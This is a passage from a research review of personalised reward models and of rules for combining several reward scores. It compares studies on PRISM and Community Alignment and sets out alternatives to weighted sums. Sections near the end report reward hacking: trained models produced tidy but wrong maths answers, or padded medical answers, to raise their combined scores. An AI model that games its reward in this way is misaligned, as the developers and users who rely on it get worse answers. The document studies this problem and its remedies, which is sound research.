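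Lee and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The table gives the percentage of new choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Whose choices | No personal weights | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | Simulated users | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| TL;DR, 150 examples per user | Annotators comparing summaries | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | Participants from many countries | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

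In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's utility is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, so the linear form is correct by construction. VRF gained 4.9 points there, but only 2.0 and 1.7 points on real people's choices. On PRISM, LoRe did no better than a model that treats everyone the same.

VRF's small gain on PRISM may not come from the personal weights. When Lee and colleagues replaced its cautious formula with the ordinary Bradley–Terry one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2 per cent, below that of the model without personal weights. The cautious formula might help because it stops the model from becoming overconfident about noisy choices, regardless of who made them. To measure what personal weights contribute, researchers have to remove them and leave everything else unchanged.

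### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla and colleagues did this with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition. They split each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The first part, w̄, is the same for all users, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. If the shared weight on some score is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.8, his personal part is 0.3. Weights can be negative, and training penalises large shared and personal parts separately. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves one reward model for everybody, so the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

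Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gathering 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Eldagla and colleagues used English-language data from 200 of these people, with a median of 225 pairs each. They also used data from 1,029 people in PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person.

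On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64 per cent of new choices correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67 per cent. All the improvement came from the shared part. The personal parts changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen person's weights.

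Eldagla and colleagues removed their penalty to check whether it had made the personal parts too small to help, but the result didn't change. The personal parts also brought no gain for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the result on Community Alignment.

They then tested the model on 60 people whose choices had not been used in training, keeping the scores and shared weights fixed and estimating only the personal part.

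| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy with shared weights | Accuracy with personal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

Personal weights never helped. They mostly fitted noise when learned from only a few comparisons, and stayed close to the shared weights when learned from more. The shared weights already worked as well for new people as for those in the training data.

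### The brackets that gave the answer away

These results conflict with the large gain that Bose and colleagues reported on PRISM, and Eldagla and colleagues found a likely reason. LoRe's published code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the reward model received the rejected text with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred response from this punctuation alone. The test data had the same flaw, so the model could also achieve high test accuracy this way.

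Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's code as published and got an accuracy of about 98 per cent. When they formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model. LoRe's paper reports 71.0 per cent rather than 98, so it's unclear how much of the published figure the inconsistent formatting explains, but LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that it had affected their results. Lee and colleagues measured 60.0 per cent for LoRe on PRISM, which is close to the corrected figure.

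On Community Alignment, LoRe also largely memorised its training data, so its personal weights described particular past choices instead of lasting tastes. Even with the corrected code, it fitted 99.5 per cent of the training choices but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones. Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5 per cent of the training choices and predicted 67 per cent of the new ones.

### Could the method have missed real differences?

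A method that can't detect personal preferences would find none even if they existed, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 simulated users whose preferences they had chosen. The users liked and disliked different combinations of ten concepts, and all judged the same pairs of responses. They disagreed on 37 per cent of the pairs. In one run, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own weights predicted their choices more accurately than another user's weights did, by 40 percentage points.

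They also added artificial preferences to the PRISM data. They split the users into two groups with opposite tastes and changed the embeddings so that each group's preferred responses differed from the rejected ones in a chosen direction. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong personal preference.

But the planted preference was very strong. Even the smaller of two additions was half as long as the typical distance between the embeddings of two responses. If that distance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the difference along each dimension would be 1/64 of it, so the planted difference would be about 30 times as large as an ordinary one. Real embeddings are less even, so this comparison is rough, but the control provides little evidence about subtle tastes.

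The average can also hide a benefit to a small minority. If personal weights improved accuracy by 0.04 for one person in 20 and did nothing for the others, average accuracy would rise by only 0.002. That is about the size of the variation between repeated fits (±0.0019), which doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people.

The result also doesn't rule out non-linear differences. Each personal part is linear in the embedding's numbers, but those numbers are complicated functions of the text, so they may capture some preferences that are non-linear in a simple score such as length. The personal parts would still miss a preference that depends on the prompt in a way the embedding doesn't reflect. Ben wants short answers about ibuprofen but detailed ones about his biopsy, so a single personal weight on length would average the two and come out near zero, even though his preferences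 are strong and easy to predict.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no reliable benefit from personal weights in these data. This is still strong evidence against assuming that a fitted weight vector describes an individual. A developer who claims it does should show that people's own weights work better for them than someone else's.

Other recent tests with human ratings don't settle the matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised responses. But those ratings came from trained annotators rather than the intended users, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the low correlation doesn't show how well a model could predict a user's own opinion. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has just one question per user, so it can't be used to estimate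 someone's weights from some of their choices and test those weights on the rest.

### What the shared weights mean

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to find out what the shared part rewards. They had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one named concept, such as confidence, helpfulness or factuality, and used the average difference between their embeddings as that concept's direction. They then measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the shared one, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Confidence had the largest cosine, at 0.077, compared with 0.065 for helpfulness and 0.035 for factuality.

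These numbers are hard to interpret. On Community Alignment, the shared direction and the existing reward model's direction had a cosine of only 0.05, but their scores for responses had a correlation of 0.75, so two directions with a low cosine can still rank responses similarly. The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For repetition, examples from two models produced directions that were partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct.

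Fitting the shared part separately to two halves of the Community Alignment users gave two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Their scores still had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices about equally well. Naming learned scores is therefore risky, especially for individuals, who provide far less data.

### Differences that the responses don't reveal

People say they want different things. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 participants to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Most participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89. Opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect the participant's own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. In addition, 332 participants wrote in something of their own under "Other".

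People largely agree on how important helpfulness and factuality are, so personal weights on those scores may explain little of how individuals differ. Their disagreements concern something the two scores leave out. However, people were speaking generally, and their statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses.

Conciseness had little chance to matter in PRISM because Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't distort the comparisons or tire the participants. Someone like Ben, who cares a lot about length, would therefore look much like everyone else in this dataset.

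Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using 60 everyday prompts. Each prompt came with a language model's default response and three others the researchers had selected. On most prompts, these three differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values: traditional and religious versus secular values, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Most people's average choices were near the middle of both dimensions, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each of the four possible combinations.

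Some of that spread is probably chance. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, so each average is based on roughly seven choices. Even people with identical tastes would get somewhat different averages from so few choices.

The language models varied much less than people. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, almost all their average scores fell in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41 per cent of people's scores. Datasets such as PRISM take their responses from models like these. When the same model gave four responses, only 15 per cent of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security.

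Suppose someone who has lost a relative asks for comfort and would like an answer that draws on their faith. If all the available responses are secular, their choice doesn't reveal this preference, and no method can learn a weight for it. Helpfulness, conciseness and factuality scores might not distinguish a religious answer from a secular one either. If so, the model needs another score, but the data can't show this because they contain no religious response to compare with a secular one.

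Zhang and colleagues showed that this matters for training. They had GPT-4o pick the response in each set that best expressed a given value, and trained models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, the trained models were hardly any better at expressing the value than before. They then asked a single model to write four responses at once, with diverse values. Models fine-tuned on these responses beat their original versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

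Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on either PRISM or Community Alignment. Responses that are too similar may partly explain this for PRISM, but Community Alignment used more diverse responses. Most choices may still depend on qualities that nearly everyone likes, or the embeddings may not represent the values in a form that a few scores can pick up.

### The case for a small shared set

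*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) offers the most direct support for describing human preferences with a small set of categories. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1 per cent of the data covered more than 89 per cent of the original preferences. Clarity appeared in 48 per cent of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39, accuracy in 29 and conciseness in 15.

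To check GPT-4o's explanations, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons and selected the likely reasons for each choice from a list. They picked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70 per cent of the time and "other reason" 8.35 per cent of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90 per cent of real preferences.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The people in the check explained somebody else's choice, so they could easily have missed a private reason. GPT-4o was told to give *stylistic* reasons, so its answers were unlikely to mention political stance or religion. Dropping the rare categories removes the preferences that only a minority holds. The 89 per cent is also a share of explanations, not of the variation in what people chose. Nobody fitted weights to individual users, so the study can't show that 21 numbers describe a person's preferences.

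Its categories also change meaning with the topic. Clarity combines 474 of the original preferences, and conciseness means something different in code than in a poem. Humour was rarely a reason for a preference in conversations about computer science but was much more common in the arts. If one person asks about both, their weight on humour has to change with the prompt. The study gives a good reason to start with more than three scores, but it doesn't show that the weights on them are stable.

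### Opposite tastes

The list of 21 scores contains both thoroughness and conciseness. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it needs two opposed scores like these to represent both people who like long answers and people who dislike them.

Eldagla and colleagues used their simulated users to measure the effect of this restriction. With one learned score, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of choices, about the same as guessing. Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, predicted 89 per cent with one score. LoRe also reached 89 per cent with two scores, because the second could be the reverse of the first. So a model with non-negative weights can still represent opposite tastes, but it may need twice as many scores.

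The simulated users had opposite tastes by design, but in the Community Alignment data, a user's total weight on a single learned score was negative in only 13 of 1,000 cases. This shows that allowing negative weights was not enough to make personal weights useful. It doesn't show that people rarely disagree about length or tone, because the score that best predicts everyone's choices is one that most people like more of.

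### Conflict within one person

Even a complete set of scores may misrepresent someone who hasn't settled how to trade them off. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that a person can hold several priorities that all carry authority and sometimes conflict. Their example is a runaway trolley that will kill either 1,000 people or the decision-maker's mother. Someone may firmly believe both in saving as many people as possible and in protecting their family, and have no set way to weigh one against the other.

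A weighted sum trades scores against each other at fixed rates. If one answer scores two points higher than another on conciseness and two points lower on both helpfulness and factuality, Ben's weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give the two answers equal utility. Two answers with identical scores also have equal utility, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice in both cases. But Ben may be torn in the first case and not care in the second, and a system that treats them as the same has no way to determine when it should ask him what he wants.

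Forcing a choice can also distort the weights. People who are torn might choose at random, decide by one favourite priority or follow some other habit. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that these habits made the learned preferences much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences. VRF gives users with mixed tastes a wider distribution, but it still predicts their choices from a single weight vector derived from that distribution.

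Some priorities concern how an assistant behaves across several responses. For example, a user may want it to be equally critical of two political parties. That user can't judge a harsh answer about one party without knowing how the assistant talks about the other. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of individual outputs can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many comparisons a person makes. They developed the argument mainly for simpler decisions, such as allocating scarce resources, and didn't measure how often people have such priorities about chatbots. For users who do, scores given to one response at a time can't fully represent their preferences, whatever the weights.

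## What do other ways of combining the scores gain, and what do they cost?

A developer who trusts the scores but doubts the weighted sum can keep the scores and combine them differently. Four answers to the ibuprofen question, again with invented scores from 0 to 4, can serve as an example. The crisp answer is the false one from earlier, and the thorough answer is complete and accurate but long. The other two are more balanced.

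| Answer | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Factuality | Sum | Sum, with a floor of 2 on factuality | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | 4 | 4 | 1 | **9** | rejected | 16 | 1 |
| Thorough | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 8.5 | **8.5** | 8 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | **18** | 2 |
| Even | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.6 | **2.5** |

Each rule selects a different answer. Changing the weights can't reproduce all of these choices, because the middling answer's scores lie on the straight line between those of the crisp and even answers. A weighted sum can at best tie the middling answer for first place.

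### The lowest score

Felix's rule, applied to all three scores, is

u = min(H, C, F)

A higher score on one quality never makes up for a lower minimum. But this rule has no weights, so it ranks answers the same way for Ana and Ben. The *Chebyshev* form brings the weights back by measuring how far each score falls short of an ideal:

u = −max( w₁(4 − H), w₂(4 − C), w₃(4 − F) )

With Ben's weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the middling answer wins because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the crisp answer. With Ana's weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the thorough answer wins easily. People can therefore have different weights even when the scores aren't combined in a weighted sum.

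*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) describes a family of rules that includes both the weighted sum and the Chebyshev form. Each rule raises the weighted shortfalls to a power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this ranks answers as a weighted sum does, and as p grows the largest shortfall dominates, as in the Chebyshev form. The Chebyshev form can select Pareto-optimal options that a weighted sum cannot select with any weights, such as Felix's balanced answer. Intermediate values of p suit someone who lets strengths only partly make up for weaknesses, but p must then be learned as well as the weights.

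The minimum ignores every score except the worst. An answer scoring 4, 4 and 2.5 ties with one scoring 2.5 on all three, so training does not favor the first. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum to the minimum breaks such ties. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists Chebyshev forms among the methods that alignment researchers already use, along with fixed weights and weights that change during training.

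### Products and geometric means

The geometric mean of three scores is

u = (H × C × F)^(1/3)

Under this rule, raising a score from 1 to 2 has the same effect as raising it from 2 to 4, so a one-point gain matters more when the score is low. Giving each score its own exponent lets the rule represent users who weigh the scores differently. But a score of zero makes the product zero, so all answers with a zero tie for last place. The rule also ranks answers as an additive utility does, so it can't represent how Clara's preference for short answers reverses.

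The largest measured gain from this kind of rule comes from molecule design, not conversation. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to alter a molecule so that some properties improved while others stayed within set limits. An attempt succeeded if it met both requirements. The table shows the results for a Mistral-based model on combinations of properties similar to those in its training.

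| Training | How it combined the properties | Success | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean of rescaled properties | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO | Arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | Smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO | Smooth minimum of rescaled properties | 47.0% | 0.59 |

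GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises each property's reward separately before combining the rewards. The smooth minimum is −log(e^(−A₁) + e^(−A₂) + …), where each A is one property's standardised reward, so the property with the lowest A has the most influence. The rescaling passes each property's score through an S-shaped curve, so a property that just reaches its target always scores 0.5.

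Training on the arithmetic mean made both models worse. Differences in scale may be part of the reason, since one property needed to change by 1.0 and the others by only 0.1 or 0.2. Gao and colleagues didn't test an arithmetic mean of the rescaled properties. But GDPO already puts the rewards on a common scale, and the arithmetic mean did even worse with it, so scale is probably not the whole explanation.

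A non-compensatory rule is also correct by definition under this success measure, because a molecule that misses one target fails however good its other properties are. When Ben compares answers, though, he might let a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another.

### Precision and the number of facts a user wants

Researchers who measure the factuality of long answers use a related rule called F1@K. Let S be the number of claims in an answer that a fact-checker can support, and N the number it can't. Then

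precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is zero if S is zero. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever precision or recall is low. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains K as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about completeness.

Suppose a short answer makes four claims, all correct, and a long one makes 20, of which 16 are correct. For a reader who wants four facts, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 0.89. For a reader who wants 20, the short answer scores 0.33 and the long one 0.80. The two readers differ only in how many facts they want, which is a number both can understand.

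Researchers have set K without asking users how many facts they want. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses the median number of facts in the models' answers on each topic, and *Precise Information Control* uses the number of claims supplied with the prompt. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports F1@K for models trained to be more factual, and notes that a high score requires both accuracy and enough detail. A high score doesn't require brevity, because an answer with 100 correct facts still scores 1 when K is four. F1@K therefore suits someone who wants at least K facts, but not David, who finds long answers tiresome.

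### Squashing each score before adding

Another option is to keep the sum but flatten the high end of each score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed

u = log σ(H − H₀) + log σ(C − C₀) + log σ(F − F₀)

where H₀, C₀ and F₀ are the scores of a reference response that counts as good enough. Well below the reference, an extra point is worth nearly one point of utility. Well above it, an extra point is worth almost nothing.

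The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which σ(H − H₀) is the probability that a judge finds the response more helpful than the reference. Because u adds the logarithms of these probabilities, it is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on every quality, provided the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. With all reference scores at 2, that chance is 27 per cent for the middling answer, 24 for the even one, 21 for the crisp one and 14 for the thorough one. With all reference scores at 4, the curves are much straighter over the range of the scores, and the crisp falsehood ranks first again.

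Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two qualities with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on one quality and 99 per cent on the other. The raw rewards of the two responses have the same sum, but the squashed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 (0.81 against 0.45).

They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. At the same distance from the starting model, adding squashed rewards gave better results than the best weighted sum of raw rewards they tried. Models trained on a single squashed reward also relied less on formatting everything as a list and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that raw rewards encouraged.

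In the main test, a response counted as a win only if another reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. This measures what the new rule was designed to achieve, so a weighted sum was at a disadvantage. The test doesn't show whether people want both qualities or would accept less of one for more of the other.

The method also needs a suitable reference score for every prompt. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt to estimate this reference for helpfulness. When they used one fixed number for all prompts, the results were worse than with ordinary training. They found no clear way to interpret weights on the squashed scores, so different users would have different references instead of different weights. For example, a user who is easily satisfied on length would have a low reference for conciseness.

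### Floors

Emma rejects any answer with factuality below 2, and constraints seem to offer what she wants. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, choose one primary quality and set floors for the others. Their method, MOPO, looks for the policy π that maximises

P₁(π) − τ·KL, subject to P₂(π) ≥ b₂ and P₃(π) ≥ b₃

Each P is the average probability that a judge prefers π's response to a comparison policy's response on one quality. Each b is a floor, and the KL term is the usual penalty.

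To solve this, the program scores each response by p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃, where each lower-case p is that response's own probability of being preferred on one quality. It raises λ₂ when the policy falls below the floor on the second quality and lowers it when the policy is above the floor. This is still a weighted sum, but the program adjusts the weights, so MOPO mainly changes what people have to specify. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that users seldom state explicit weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Suitable floors are also hard to know in advance, so the program, not the user, sets each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved.

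These floors also apply to average scores. Suppose a policy's answers score 4 for factuality three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average is 3, well above Emma's floor, but she would reject a quarter of its answers. To protect her, a developer has to apply the floor to each response, for instance by discarding those that fall below it.

In one test, MOPO scored higher than PARM, a single model that takes weights as input, on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). All the scores came from reward models and were normalised.

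### Weights that depend on the prompt

A weighted sum can represent Ben's different wishes for ibuprofen and biopsy answers if the weights change with the prompt:

u(x, y) = w₁(x)·H(x, y) + w₂(x)·C(x, y) + w₃(x)·F(x, y)

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described an influential early version, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts 19 scores for each response, and a small *gating network* computes 19 weights from the prompt. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A question that invites a dangerous answer should produce a large weight on safety, and a maths problem should produce larger weights on helpfulness. Most of the scores rose with response length, so the developers first subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation.

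ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. The published comparison doesn't include a version with 19 fixed weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from letting the weights vary. The extra scores, the extra data and the correction for length could also have helped.

The gating network changes the weights with the prompt, but it gives everyone who types the same prompt the same weights, so it doesn't account for differences between people. Accounting for both would require learning how each user's weights change with the prompt, from comparisons across many kinds of prompt.

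### Letting a judge weigh the whole rubric

Many developers now score open-ended answers with a *rubric*, a checklist written for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use one. In *explicit aggregation*, a judge model checks each item separately and a program computes the weighted sum. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge model receives the response and the whole rubric, with each item's importance described in words, and returns a single score, so nobody has to tune numerical weights. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses implicit aggregation with two judges and gives more influence to the more confident one.

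Weighted sums remain the default, and they have the same calibration problem with judge-scored items as with reward models. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good responses from bad ones more sharply on some items than on others, so items with equal weights can have unequal influence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much it matters how scores are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. They measured *coverage*, the share of points earned on detailed checklists like those used in training. They also measured *appropriateness*, which depends on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

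| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, in groups that count only if all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Under the weighted sum, the policy could make up the points lost for a missed decision by adding easy advice. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the policy's 10,900-character reply to "My baby has a fever" failed both physician criteria.

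The last row shows ProRubric, the researchers' own method. It sorts the items into two to five groups and gives a group's points only if the response meets every item in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the response does something such as delay urgent care. Points from different groups still add up, so padding still raises the score, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with ProRubric, up from 3,000 before.

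Judging the whole rubric at once worked about as well as ProRubric in medicine, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. None of the methods restored medical appropriateness to its level before training. A language model scored all of these answers, so the experiment measured how well they met physicians' written criteria according to that model, not how well they matched what patients wanted.

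*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither different weights nor a tree-shaped grouping consistently improved the accuracy of rubric scores when the items and the judgements on them were held fixed. But it tested only evaluation and didn't train a policy on the scores. The choice of combining rule may matter more in training, which pushes the policy towards answers that the rules score differently.

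### How training exploits a fixed sum

The same problem can arise with only three rewards that all measure something useful. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. A short, correctly formatted wrong answer earns two points out of three. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26 to 9 per cent. Once nearly all the sampled answers were wrong, the model had few correct ones to learn from.

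The proposed remedy, AMRP, changes the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight when its average is below that of the others, when it varies a lot and when it has stopped improving. The table shows averages over three sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
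| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP made the model much more accurate, but the last column shows that the model with fixed weights scored higher under the equal weights the developers had set. Those weights were wrong for anyone who has no use for a wrong answer, however tidy, and AMRP helped by moving away from them.

On questions that required citations, the policy trained with fixed weights improved its citations more than its correctness. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMRP raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4, so training with fixed weights had missed a policy that scores higher under those same weights. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which rise and fall together, AMRP raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

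The training algorithm matters too. With the same fixed weights, PPO reached 54.3 per cent accuracy on the maths problems and GRPO reached 37.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the hacking to aggregation, but GRPO seems to have made it much worse.

### Training for a non-linear objective

Ordinary GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It can therefore train on any rule that gives each response its own number, such as the minimum or the product of its scores. It can't directly handle an objective such as the minimum of the policy's *average* scores, because the value of one response then depends on the policy's other responses.

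Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, solve this by computing a new reward at each step. Their method samples responses, estimates the policy's current averages and calculates how much the objective would rise if each response became slightly more likely. It uses that number as the reward for one GRPO update, then repeats the process.

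Suppose a policy averages 3 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, and the objective is the smooth minimum −log(½e^(−H̄) + ½e^(−C̄)), where the bars mark averages. The temporary reward is then about 0.12 × H + 0.88 × C, and the weights become more equal as average conciseness catches up with average helpfulness. Takakura and colleagues prove that the method converges for a class of objectives that includes minimums and smooth minimums of certain average rewards.

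This wouldn't help Felix. He cares about the scores of the one answer he reads, not the policy's average scores, so ordinary GRPO suits him better.

The main experiments instead aimed to train one policy to serve people who pick from several samples. With two reward functions that favoured lengths of 50 and 150, standard GRPO produced medium-length answers that suited neither, while the new method produced both short and long ones. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the new method achieved better trade-offs when a reward model chose the best of four responses, but not when the policy gave only one.

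### What the alternatives would ask of users

A weighted sum of three scores needs two ratios between weights and a setting for consistency. A Chebyshev rule may also need an ideal level for each score, and the log-sigmoid rule needs a reference level for each score. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher scores are better, so it needs far more ratings than one person is likely to give.

It is also hard to tell from ordinary comparisons which rule someone uses. With two scores graded from 0 to 4, there are 25 possible score combinations and 300 pairs of them. Ranking by the sum and ranking by the minimum give opposite orders for only ten of those pairs, so a developer would need to write questions about such pairs on purpose.

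Some settings are easier to understand than weights. "No answer with a serious factual error" and "about ten facts" make sense to most people, but few could choose a power p or check whether a gating network's 19 weights were right for them. When a judge weighs a whole rubric, there may be no numbers to inspect.

Strict rules can also slow learning. When ProRubric put all its items into one group and gave credit only if every item was met, all the responses in about two-thirds of the sampled sets received the same reward, so the policy could learn nothing from those sets. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so requiring every item in a group to be met may not be necessary.

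Every rule for combining the scores can be gamed, though in different ways. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so an error in that score can determine what the policy learns. If a conciseness model scores a necessary warning as padding, the policy may learn to drop the warning. As long as conciseness remains the lowest score, the resulting losses in helpfulness and factuality don't count against the policy, as they would under a weighted sum. A judge that gives one overall score may reward length or style instead of substance.

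The gains from these alternatives were measured with reward models, judge models, automatic checks, a benchmark with one correct choice per pair and software that predicts the properties of molecules. None of them shows that an alternative satisfies particular people better. Developers could start to test this by showing people sets of answers on which the rules disagree, like the four at the beginning. They could then fit a rule to each person's choices, test it on new choices, as with personal weights, and compare it with a weighted sum.

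## Can one set of weights stand for a whole population?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that every user's utility really is a weighted sum of the same scores. A developer may still want one model for everybody, especially since the studies of individual fits found personal weights so hard to learn. The obvious choice is to average the users' weights. If user i has weights wᵢ and a response has scores φ(x, y), then for n users

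average utility = (1/n)·Σ wᵢ·φ(x, y) = w̄·φ(x, y)

where w̄ is the average weight vector. Ranking responses by the average weights is therefore the same as ranking them by average utility.

Suppose 60 per cent of users weigh two scores (0.9, 0.1) and 40 per cent weigh them (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.58, 0.42).

| Response | Scores | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
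| A | (4, 0) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.32 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.68 |
| C | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

Averaging the weights selects C, which is nobody's favourite. A majority vote selects A, which scores 0.4 for 40 per cent of users. With personal weights, every user could have had an option that scored 3.6.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Averaging assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone, and we can't tell from people's rankings whether it is. If we triple the minority's weights, they rank the responses as before, but B now scores highest under the average weights. If we instead multiply the majority's weights by 1.5, A scores highest.

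Requiring everyone's weights to sum to 1 puts them on a common scale, but only by convention. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently get larger weights. Larger weights don't necessarily mean that they care more about the answer, because they may choose consistently when they find the question easy.

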